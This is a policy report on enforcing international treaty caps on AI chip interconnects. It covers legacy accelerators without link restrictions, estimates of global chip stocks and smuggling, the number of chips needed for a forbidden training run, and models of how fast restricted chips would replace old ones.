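# AI chips already in use and treaty limits on chip-to-chip links

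## What a link restriction is and why chips already in use lack one

Several proposals for international AI agreements would limit the size of the computer clusters on which companies and states train AI models. One way to do this is to restrict the links between chips so that a small group can work together at full speed but a group of thousands cannot. Chip makers could build this restriction into future chips, but the chips that data centres run today lack it. A treaty that covered only new chips would leave each party free to train on its old ones.

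### Accelerators, clusters and their links

An accelerator, or AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is built to multiply and add very large tables of numbers, which is most of the arithmetic in AI. A single accelerator is far too slow to train a leading model. *Wafer-scale Computing* (2023), a review of very large chips, explains that makers can no longer add many transistors to a single conventional chip. Operators therefore join accelerators into a cluster. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 H100s.

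Two kinds of link connect the chips in a cluster. Inside a server, which typically holds eight accelerators, or a rack of up to 72, Nvidia's chips exchange data over short, very fast connections called NVLink. Data going beyond the server or rack travels over the data-centre network, through network cards, cables and switches. Nvidia's own design for a large cluster pairs NVLink with a network that runs at 800 gigabits per second. For the previous generation, the study notes *AI / ML Infrastructure* put NVLink at about 900 gigabytes per second for each chip and the network at about 50 (400 gigabits). The notes are undated and unsigned, which makes them a weak source, but 400 gigabits is a standard network speed, and a chip can usually exchange data with its near neighbours more than ten times faster than with the rest of the cluster.

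Training needs both layers. A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and training corrects them gradually. In data parallelism, the most common arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and works through its own share of the training text. At the end of every step, each group has a list of proposed corrections, called gradients, with one for each parameter. The cluster has to average all the lists and send the result back to every group so that the copies stay identical. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, each list has 405 billion entries, and each group produces a new one every few seconds.

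Answering users, called inference, requires far less data to move in and out of a group of chips than training does. A large model is still spread over several chips because it does not fit in the memory of one, and those chips exchange a great deal of data. But only users' text enters the group and only replies leave it, and groups do not need to keep in step with each other. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of superintelligent AI, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that a group of 128 H100s moves about 1.5 million times more data in and out when it trains Llama by the ordinary method than when it serves users. A limit on the speed of links between groups could therefore be set low enough to hinder ordinary training but high enough to allow inference.

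### The interconnect cap

An interconnect cap is a treaty rule that limits how many accelerators may exchange data at high speed, or how fast they may do so outside a permitted group, called a pod. Engineers also use "pod" for any set of chips that shares fast links. A link restriction is the technical feature, in the chip or around it, that enforces the cap. A treaty can include an interconnect cap even when no chip has a link restriction.

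A cap on link speed is appealing because it would leave most uses of the chips unaffected. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) presents it as a narrower tool than refusing to sell a country chips, because the buyer could still run models and train small ones and would lose only the ability to assemble a very large cluster. It also warns that a poorly designed limit could hurt other work that needs fast links, and it leaves the choice of speed to further research.

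How low to set the limit is still an open question. In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, asked for comment on limiting traffic outside a pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. Scher and Thiergart's worked example, which they call illustrative, arrived at a limit 8,000 times lower. Much of the difference comes from their allowance for distributed training, which lets pods work alone for longer and compress what they send. Start-ups have already used such methods to train models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Those models are small compared with Llama's 405 billion parameters. Still, because of this trend, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends caps only alongside other measures that track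 or limit total computing power. Distributed training could weaken a cap on old and new chips alike, which is a reason to choose a low limit and keep the power to lower it later.

### Two designs for new chips

Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the best-known design, called the fixed set, in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* in January 2024. The O'Gara paper, which Kulp co-wrote, describes how it would work. The manufacturer assembles a number of accelerators into a pod and authorises each one to connect at high speed only with the others in it. The accelerators can still exchange data with anything else, but slowly. A root of trust, a part of the chip whose keys and first instructions nobody can alter after manufacture, authenticates the arrangement. The chips check for changed firmware and extra chips on their links,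 and shut down if they find either.

Accelerators in big clusters fail often enough that operators must swap them regularly, but a replacement chip won't be on a pod's fixed list. If the list can never change, each failure permanently shrinks the pod. Allowing changes avoids this, but whoever controls them could use them to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues leave open the research question of whether the list can be updated securely.

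Their alternative is an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip can link to. Each chip holds a secret key that identifies it, and when two chips are cabled together, each must prove that it holds a valid key before any data moves. Each chip also counts its partners. Only a trusted body, such as a regulator, can raise the permitted number, and if it lowers the number, the chips cut back their connections. A variant encrypts all data leaving the chip and limits cluster size by controlling who receives the keys. The H100 already has encryption circuits for its connection to the server's main processor, but NVLink would probably need its own.

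Either design has to cover every route out of the chip. If it limits NVLink but not the connection to the main processor, an operator could send data through that processor to other accelerators. That route is slower, but perhaps not slow enough for the restriction to work. Limits on cluster size also have a weakness of their own. Under data parallelism, pods need to share only one averaged list of gradients, so an attacker who defeats the restriction on a few chips may be able to use them as a bridge between many pods whose restrictions still work. If each chip needed its own licence, the attacker would have to defeat the restriction on every chip.

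### No accelerator has one yet

Ansari surveyed 20 proposed hardware controls and gave each one of four ratings: currently deployable, near-term, requires R&D, or speculative. On the H100, NVLink already gives a small group of chips fast links, but the restriction on bandwidth outside the group does not yet exist. Ansari rated limits inside the chip speculative, the lowest rating, which he reserves for concepts with no clear path to a working product. He rated cluster-size limits enforced by outside infrastructure two steps higher, as near-term. He based the ratings on published literature, not on tests of chips, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

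Others sound more hopeful, though mostly about the components. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes that leading chips already contain many of the necessary parts, such as hardware that lets an outsider check which software a chip is running. It also warns that commercial versions of these parts are not designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip, and it estimates that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. A treaty between rivals has to assume that kind of attacker. Under such a treaty, a chip would count as restricted only if the other parties accepted that its link restriction worked, and no chip meets that standard.

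If a treaty with an interconnect cap came into force now, every AI chip in the world would be a legacy chip, meaning one made without a link restriction. So would any chip made between the treaty's signing and the first restricted chip model.

Some years later, a country would own both kinds of chip. Imagine that the treaty allows pods of up to 128 chips and that the country has 20,000 accelerators of equal power, of which 16,000 are restricted and 4,000 are legacy chips from before the restriction. The restricted chips make up 125 pods, and inspectors who test any of them will find nothing wrong. But the legacy chips don't check what is at the other end of the cable, so the country can wire all 4,000 into a single cluster, about 31 times the legal size. Restricted chips would be of little use in that cluster because their links to the other chips would stay slow. The country can instead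 use them for its chatbots and translation services, which run well on restricted pods, and free every legacy chip for training.

Although the new chips comply with the treaty, they make the violation easier because they take over permitted work that the old chips would otherwise have done. Whether 4,000 chips are enough to matter depends on how large a training run the treaty is meant to prevent.

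### Four answers, and what the proposals assume

There are four things a treaty could require for legacy chips.

1. Update the firmware, the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its hardware, links included. The maker would write a version that opens fast links only to approved chips, and owners would install it.
2. Restrict the links from outside. The chip stays as it is, and the operator changes the network equipment around it so that little data can leave each pod.
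3. Declare and confine. Each party hands over a list of its chips and keeps them at known sites under inspection.
4. Retire them, by destroying the chips or disabling them for good.

The first two are retrofits, which add a link restriction to a chip or its surroundings after the sale. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forum post with a short passage on legacy chips, lists similar options and adds a ban on making more chips without the new features. Such a ban belongs in any serious treaty draft, since the stock of legacy chips would otherwise keep growing, but it does not affect chips already sold.

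Most of the literature on chip-level controls concerns new chips. A manufacturer would implement RAND's fixed set. According to its subtitle, the RAND paper is about technical ways to exempt products from US export controls, and an exporter seeking an exemption has not shipped the chip yet, so the paper does not address chips already in use. CNAS likewise proposes a security module on all high-performance data-centre AI chips, to block any chip that lacks valid firmware or, where the rules require one, a current licence. It suggests firmware updates as a first step, but only for chips on their way to places with a high risk of smuggling, and those updates would carry an early form of the licence, with no limit on links. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) covers a different control, and its stronger design also has to wait for upcoming generations of chips. Firmware that uses existing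 security hardware is the quickest way to get an off-switch, but sophisticated physical attacks could defeat it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts much more weight on firmware. It holds that an update could make a chip connect only to a predefined list of approved chips, without a physical redesign. This would do in software what the fixed set does at the factory. If this is right, much of the legacy problem could be solved by getting owners to install an update. But the main worry in that chapter is smuggled chips in the hands of terrorists or small hostile states. The paper concedes that firmware measures "are not intended to achieve perfect security" and expects protection to improve as newer chips replace older ones. Scher and Thiergart start from a harder case, a government with large resources that wants to break the treaty on its own soil. Instead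 of relying on the chip to enforce the limit, they would put special network equipment around it and use cameras and inspectors to watch the equipment. They say this version, unlike the fixed set, can be fitted to chips already in use.

MIRI's later draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), goes further still. It would have governments locate existing chips and gather them in monitored facilities, and it would ban holding more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, whatever chip supplies it.) Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, because Scher and colleagues doubt that anything less can establish what the chips are doing. Under this arrangement, it makes little difference whether a chip has a link restriction.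 The draft relies instead on governments finding nearly all of their chips and letting foreign inspectors watch them.

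## How many accelerators exist and how many a violation would need

MIRI's draft treaty depends on governments finding nearly all of their accelerators. The fraction they can miss depends on how many exist and how many a party would have to hide to train a forbidden model. Repeating the largest publicly known training run would take about 145,000 H100s running for 100 days. That is less than 1% of the world's stock, and estimates of the stock are uncertain by far more than 1%.

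### The world stock

No official count of the world's accelerators exists. The most complete public estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and that about 16 million of these were running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to operation.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the estimate, calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. These operations are arithmetic on numbers eight binary digits long. Google's TPU v7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is a rough guide because chips fall short of their peak ratings by different amounts in practice.

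According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If the stock kept growing at that pace after December 2025, it reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. Because that figure is an extrapolation, the shares below use the December 2025 figure of 20 million.

Nvidia chips supply over 60% of this computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google's TPUs come next, with almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in place, equivalent to a little under a million H100s. AMD and Huawei supply most of the rest.

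Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, not counting China. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the Blackwells had nearly twice the total computing power of the Hoppers, although Nvidia began shipping Blackwells only in late 2024.

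Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI calculated. Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips.

Just under a quarter of the stock, between 4 and 5 million H100-equivalents, belongs to everyone else. Epoch AI has separate estimates for a few of these owners, such as Elon Musk's company xAI. It puts the rest into a category called "Other", which it has not comprehensively broken down. The owners in this group hold about 30 times as many chips as the example violation requires, and least is known about them.

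The companies that use accelerators often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, and together with xAI they probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Most of the world's accelerators were therefore used for other work, and a treaty that covered only the best-known laboratories would miss them. The locations of accelerators are even harder to establish. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database covered 86 sites in September 2026, which held an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

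### How the estimates work and how wrong they can be

Chip makers seldom disclose how many chips they sell, so most estimates divide revenue by price. For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported revenue from AI computing, which was $111 billion in the nine months to October 2025. It splits that revenue among chip models using remarks from earnings calls, then divides each model's share by its estimated average price.

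The price per chip is the weakest part of the estimate. Huang's figures of 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion imply $25,000 each. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of the revenue to that generation, which gives 5 million chips at $25,000 each or 4.2 million at $30,000.

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which helps design them and manages their production. Epoch AI estimates how much of Broadcom's revenue comes from Google, then estimates the price of each chip from the cost of its parts and a profit margin of about 60%. This gives about $12,000 for the TPU v7. One research firm put the price at $8,000, which would mean 50% more chips for the same money.

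Analysts can also estimate chip numbers from production capacity. Advanced chips need a step called packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a limited number of packaging lines. Morgan Stanley forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025 based on the lines set aside for Amazon. The forecast was close to the number Amazon later disclosed. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates.

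Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for a given chip in a given quarter span a factor of about two from bottom to top. Two checks against company disclosures give a better feel for the error:

- Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million Blackwells by October 2025, against Huang's 3 million. The difference, about 460,000 chips, is worth over a million H100s.
- In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. Amazon's disclosure a month later brought the figure down to 1.4 million, a correction worth about 740,000 H100s.

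The first gap is about eight times the 145,000 chips in the example violation, and the second is about five times. Epoch AI knows Nvidia's sales better than any other maker's. A negotiator can use sales estimates like these to judge roughly how large a country's stock is, but not whether a declaration leaves out enough chips for a training run. That would take records of individual chips, which a later section covers. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its count, though it expects them to make little difference while the stock grows so fast.

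### China's chips, bought and smuggled

A Western government would most want to check China's stock, which is among the hardest to count. Chinese companies held about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024, according to New York Times figures cited in Chip Briefing's newsletter, *Weekly*. Over the past year, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of these chips, at least by rated speed.

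Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the older Ascend 910B chips and 653,000 of the newer 910C. The brokerage Bernstein estimated 350,000 of each. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000 chips in total, perhaps because it counted only those made entirely inside China. By Epoch AI's ratings, the first two estimates come to about 560,000 and 390,000 H100-equivalents, and the Commerce figure to 155,000 at most. Chinese officials would know the true number, but a treaty partner would have to trust their figure or inspect the factories.

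Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI used two methods to reach this estimate.

From the export side, Epoch AI added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege went missing, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted for false allegations and scaled up for undetected cases, and the scaling up affects the estimate most. Epoch AI's median assumption was that about a quarter of the smuggling had come to light, but this is little better than an informed guess because it is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

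The study also made an estimate from the Chinese side by multiplying the number of grey-market dealers by the chips each one handled. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The export-side method gave a median of 530,000 chips, and the dealer method gave 700,000. The similar results give the estimates some support, although both methods rely on journalism about the same trade and probably count some of the same chips.

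Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports, but Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s, three-quarters of the number in the example violation. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none did.

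Other evidence points to a large trade. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, tracked chips through six months of government records and concluded that its count almost certainly understates the total.

Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000, is twice the example violation. Smuggled chips also complicate the baseline declaration, the list of existing chips that each party hands over when the treaty starts. Sellers' records place these chips in other countries, and China would have to admit to the smuggling to declare them. Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad sit in other countries' data centres and belong to other owners, so a treaty that assigned chips by location would count them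 as the host country's, even though a Chinese developer decides what they do.

### Which chips a treaty should cover

A treaty needs to define which chips it covers, and existing definitions leave gaps. American export controls identify AI chips by performance, under the categories 3A090 and 4A090. The main test in the October 2023 version covered chips that scored 4,800 or more, where the score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the width in bits of the numbers the chip works on. The H100 scores nearly 16,000. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to score just under 2,400, and the US did not restrict it until April 2025.

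A treaty that copied the main test would leave out the H20. China probably bought about 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to about 224,000 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* That is more than the example violation needs. The H20 has unusually fast memory, which makes it arguably better than the H100 at answering users. A definition should therefore cover any chip that exceeds a threshold for either arithmetic or memory speed.

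A rule that takes effect only when a designer sells a chip can miss chips that cloud companies design for themselves. Google was the only direct customer for its TPUs until 2026, and other companies rented them. Epoch AI expected sales to outside customers such as Anthropic to begin in 2026, but a rule on sales would still miss the TPUs that Google kept. A treaty would have to apply to chips when they are made or possessed, and it would have to cover chips that public counts omit. Epoch AI tracks six designers but not Meta, which paid Broadcom about $987 million in 2024 and was one of the two main buyers of Broadcom's custom AI chips. Epoch AI also counts Nvidia's L40, a less powerful data-centre chip, as zero because it lacks sales information.

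Epoch AI leaves consumer graphics cards out of its totals, though some people use them for AI. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card when the 2023 rule came in, scored above the rule's threshold of 4,800, so the rule covered it. It performs about a third as many 8-bit operations as an H100, so about 440,000 of them would equal the example violation by that measure. But the card has no NVLink connector and much less memory than an H100, which makes it a poor choice for training a very large model. A treaty could avoid registering every gaming computer by covering consumer cards only when someone gathers many in one place.

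Definitions based on whole clusters are easier to administer, but they leave a different gap, because an operator could keep every site below the threshold and still own enough chips for a violation. Ansari recounts that a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud companies to report clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations a second and a network faster than 100 gigabits per second. At the H100's usual rating, that is about 100,000 chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets a far lower threshold of thousands of AI chips in use for several months. It also treats large, scattered collections of chips as something inspectors must look for separately from known data centres.

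### How many chips a violation needs

The largest training run known to the public produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and it still headed Epoch AI's list in July 2026. The number of chips needed to repeat it is the number of operations divided by what one chip can do in the time available:

chips = operations ÷ (rated speed × efficiency × seconds)

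An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs lose much of that to waiting for data, and 40% of the rated speed is a reasonable estimate of what they achieve. Performing 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds) would therefore take 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶), or about 145,000 H100s. That is 0.7% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and under 0.4% of the 40 million extrapolated for autumn 2026.

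Training in 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic can halve the number of chips a violation would need. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about twice its 16-bit rate. Epoch AI says that 8-bit training is now widespread at the main AI laboratories. A violator who used it throughout would need about 72,000 H100s. A government willing to wait a year could manage with fewer than a third of the chips.

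| Training run | H100s needed | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 16-bit, 100 days | 145,000 | 0.7% |
| The same run in 8-bit | 72,000 | 0.4% |
| The same run in 16-bit over a year | 40,000 | 0.2% |
| 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, 16-bit, 100 days | 725,000 | 3.6% |
| 10²⁵ operations, 16-bit, 100 days | 2,900 | 0.01% |

The fourth row allows for growth. Training runs for leading language models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a 2026 run on that trend would use about 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations. Developers may already have completed a run that large without publishing its size. The last row uses the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A treaty with that limit would have to account for almost every accelerator in the world, because a few thousand left out would be enough to violate it.

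The count in physical chips depends heavily on the model. The next table uses Epoch AI's ratings.

| Accelerator | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips equal to 145,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 970,000 |
| Google TPU v5e | 0.20 | 730,000 |
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 460,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 0.35 | 410,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 215,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 190,000 |
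| Google TPU v7 | 2.3 | 63,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.5 | 58,000 |

To limit undeclared computing power, inspectors would do better to start with Blackwells and TPU v7s than with the much more numerous older chips, because one missing B200 matters as much as eight missing A100s.

The accuracy required of a chip count also differs between parties. The five large American companies own about 14 million H100-equivalents, so the United States could hide the example violation by leaving out 1% of their chips. China has about 1.8 million if Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling is right, and it would have to hide 8%. Allowing both sides the same percentage error would therefore favour the larger holder. A treaty could avoid this by setting the same permitted discrepancy, in H100-equivalents, for each party.

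### What lowers the number over time

Better algorithms reduce the operations needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI expects these gains to let smaller, cheaper models soon match today's best, but gives no yearly rate. If the requirement halved every year, after three years a violator could match Grok 4 with about 18,000 H100s in 100 days, and a legacy stock that was too small to matter when the treaty began could be large enough. A limit written as a fixed number of operations would not account for this, so the treaty needs a way to lower it.

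Larger sites shorten a training run. In August 2024 the largest data centre in the world held about 80,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. That was too few to repeat the Grok 4 run in 100 days. Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, now has about 700,000 and could repeat the run in three weeks. If any such site held legacy chips and fell outside the treaty's inspections, the interconnect cap would have failed there.

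A violator doesn't need a large site if training can run across many small ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could combine for a single large training run, using methods that need little communication between sites. Twenty-nine such groups would supply 145,000 H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice the power of its chips, so a single site with all 145,000 would need about 200 megawatts, as much as a small city. Each of the 29 smaller sites would need only about 7 megawatts, and many ordinary buildings use that much.

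Distributed methods lose some efficiency, so a run over slow links might need more chips or more time than estimated here. Even so, inspectors can no longer rely on a forbidden cluster being too large to hide, and have to account for chips in groups of a few thousand.

### Work that restricted chips can do for a violator

The calculation so far assumes that legacy chips do the whole run, which may not be necessary. Restricted chips can take over ordinary AI services, as in the example of the country with 20,000 accelerators. They can also do part of the forbidden training, because a growing part of training consists of inference.

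Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of existing text. Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, so a pod of restricted chips can do it at full speed. A violator would use the legacy cluster to adjust the parameters.

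Each pod also needs a copy of the model, which keeps changing during reinforcement learning. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 405 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. At 1 gigabyte per second, the limit on which the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comment, a pod could load a new copy in about seven minutes. At Scher and Thiergart's limit, which is 8,000 times lower, loading would take over five weeks, and the pod would be generating attempts with a model long out of date.

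Under the lower cap, a violator could still send only the parameters that had changed a lot, or carry the model in on disks, so inspectors would have to watch storage devices as well as cables. It could also skip the updates and have a finished model write training text for a new one. Each pod would then load its model only once, so a five-week wait at the start might be acceptable.

Developers seldom publish how much of a run consists of such generation, so the evidence is thin. When xAI launched Grok 4, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took about as much computing as pre-training. The chart did not separate the computing used to write attempts from the computing used to adjust the model. If generation took nearly all of the reinforcement-learning half, restricted chips could in principle have done almost half of the Grok 4 run, and the number of legacy chips needed would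 fall from 145,000 to slightly more than 72,000. If generation took 80% of a run's operations, the number would be 29,000.

Restricted chips will probably be good at generating training text. Generating text depends on memory speed as much as on arithmetic, and H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic. Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which work through long tasks by generating text step by step, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The chips a treaty restricts would all be new models, so if that trend continues, a count in H100-equivalents will understate how much training text they could produce.

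If every chip matched an H100, the country with 16,000 restricted chips and 4,000 legacy chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, using 8-bit arithmetic at 40% efficiency. That would be enough to train another Grok 4. If 80% of the operations went into generating text, the restricted chips could do that work inside legal pods and the legacy chips could do the rest. These assumptions favour the violator, since xAI's chart implies that generation took a smaller share in Grok 4, and chips that generate text often spend more of their time waiting for memory. But an inspector who counted only the legacy chips would estimate that the country could perform 10²⁶ operations in the year, a fifth of the total for all its chips.

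## How long new chips take to outweigh the old

Firms first have to develop a link restriction that other countries accept, which could take 18 months to four years if CNAS's estimate holds. Once manufacturers ship restricted chips, legacy chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. If every new accelerator then carried a restriction and the stock kept growing at its most recently measured rate, legacy chips would fall to a tenth of the total in about two and a half years. Nearly all of that fall would come from growth in the total, because few of the old chips would have gone out of service, and a violator could still use the rest.

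### Developing the first restricted chip

CNAS's range covers only engineering work at leading chip firms, not the steps that follow. Most of that work is on physical security. The firms would have to build chips that either show lasting signs of tampering or resist it altogether. CNAS expected chips that show tampering to come earlier and to suit places that inspectors can visit, with stronger protection in later generations. A cap on which chips may link up would be a further feature, so the range may be too short for it.

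Ansari adds "a further 4 years for sufficiently widespread deployment" and credits the figure to the same CNAS team. He doesn't explain how the team reached it or what counts as sufficiently widespread. CNAS's own summary of the report gives only the development range, so the 4-year figure needs support from another source.

The history of number formats, the ways chips represent numbers in binary, gives some evidence of how long new chips take to outweigh old ones. Developers need new hardware to use a new format, and Epoch AI found that past formats took three to four years to become widespread. The comparison is loose, because developers also had to rewrite software and could choose when to switch. Growth in total computing power is a better guide. If the total grows at least 1.8 times a year, legacy chips fall below 10% of it within four years, and recent growth has been well above that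 rate.

The two estimates add up to five and a half to eight years from the start of work. Firms that began in October 2026 would finish between spring 2032 and autumn 2034.

Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips, which would avoid the wait for new ones.

### A model of turnover

The second wait depends on how fast the stock grows and how fast old chips leave it. Suppose that from some date every new accelerator is restricted. Let G be the factor by which the world's total computing power grows each year, and d the rate at which legacy chips go out of service. After t years, with e standing for the mathematical constant 2.718:

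legacy share = e^(−dt) ÷ G^t

The numerator is the share of the legacy stock still in service, and the denominator is the factor by which the total stock has grown. If G is 2 and no chips retire, the total doubles in a year and all the added chips are restricted, so legacy chips are half of the stock. If d is 0.2, about 18% of the remaining legacy chips go out of service each year, and their average life is five years.

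| Case | G | d | Legacy chips fall to 50% | Legacy chips fall to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total doubles every 7 months | 3.3 | 0 | 0.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Latest measured growth | 2.6 | 0 | 0.7 years | 2.4 years |
| Growth of Chinese companies' stock, 2024–25 | 2.2 | 0 | 0.9 years | 3.0 years |
| Total doubles every year | 2 | 0 | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| Treaty slows growth to 25% a year | 1.25 | 0.2 | 1.6 years | 5.4 years |
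| Treaty freezes the total | 1 | 0.2 | 3.5 years | 11.5 years |

In the last row, owners may replace a retired chip with a restricted one of equal power but may not otherwise add chips. The old chips' share therefore falls only as they retire, and it would stay at 100% if none did.

The retirement rate, d, has little effect on the timing while the stock grows quickly. At a G of 2.6, raising d from zero to 0.2 brings the 10% mark forward from 2.4 years to 2.0. Under a freeze, the timing depends entirely on d, and an average chip life of nine years instead of five would move the 10% mark from 11.5 years to almost 21.

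The country with 16,000 restricted chips and 4,000 legacy chips has a legacy share of 20%. If its stock was all legacy chips at the switch and grew by a factor of 2.6 a year, it would reach that mix 20 months later.

### How fast the stock is growing

The doubling time of seven months comes from Epoch AI, which fitted a trend to the computing power sold each quarter since 2022. Sales grew 3.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. That trend includes 2023, when demand jumped after the release of ChatGPT and Nvidia's H100 became available to meet it. A newer Epoch AI estimate has quarterly additions growing about sixfold that year and about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At 2.5-fold a year, the 10% mark comes after 30 months instead of 23.

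These figures are for sales, but the model depends on how fast the stock grows. If sales grow at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, but the two can differ for a while. Epoch AI estimated that the stock tripled in 2025, while the computing power installed that year was 2.7 times the amount installed in 2024. The 2.6 in the table is Epoch AI's latest figure for annual growth in capacity.

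Growth could slow further. The latest data contain some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, reaches customers in volume. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors will check the returns before each expansion, and that expansions will take longer as projects get bigger. The paper is about spending on the largest AI models, so it applies only indirectly to the world's stock of chips. Even so, a negotiator would be unwise to assume that growth will stay at 2.6 for the next decade.

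Growth rates also differ between treaty parties. The figures in Chip Briefing imply that Chinese companies' stock, excluding smuggled chips, grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, legacy chips would make up 21% of the stock two years after the switch, compared with 15% if the stock grew by a factor of 2.6 a year. Export controls can stop a country from buying new accelerators, which would keep its legacy share high for much longer.

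### What happened when earlier generations took over

Nvidia has replaced its main AI chip several times, which allows a rough test of the model. Epoch AI reconstructed the computing power of every Nvidia data-centre generation by quarter and found that the total had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. The Ampere generation, which includes the A100, grew from 4% of the total in spring 2020 to 49% a year later and 87% by the end of 2022. Hopper's share grew from 3% in early 2023 to 49% a year later and 77% by the end of 2024.

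With G at 2.3 and no retirements, the model predicts that a new generation makes up 77% of the stock after a little under two years, which fits Hopper, and 87% after about two and a half years, which fits Ampere. The agreement is encouraging but isn't independent proof, because Epoch AI could directly observe only about a fifth of the stock and assumed that the rest had the same mix of chips.

The same study found that an older generation falls below half of the total about four years after its introduction. This does not support Ansari's four years of deployment, because the two periods start at different points. Epoch AI's period includes the years when the older generation was the newest chip on sale. Counted from the successor's arrival, the halfway point came after about one year.

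### Old models stay on sale

In the model, every new chip is restricted from a single date, but past transitions between chip generations were slower. Nvidia shipped its first H100s in the third quarter of 2022. Epoch AI estimates that it then sold about 430,000 more A100s and A800s (a version of the A100 for China) before the end of 2023. Those chips had the computing power of about 135,000 H100s, close to the 145,000 needed for the example violation.

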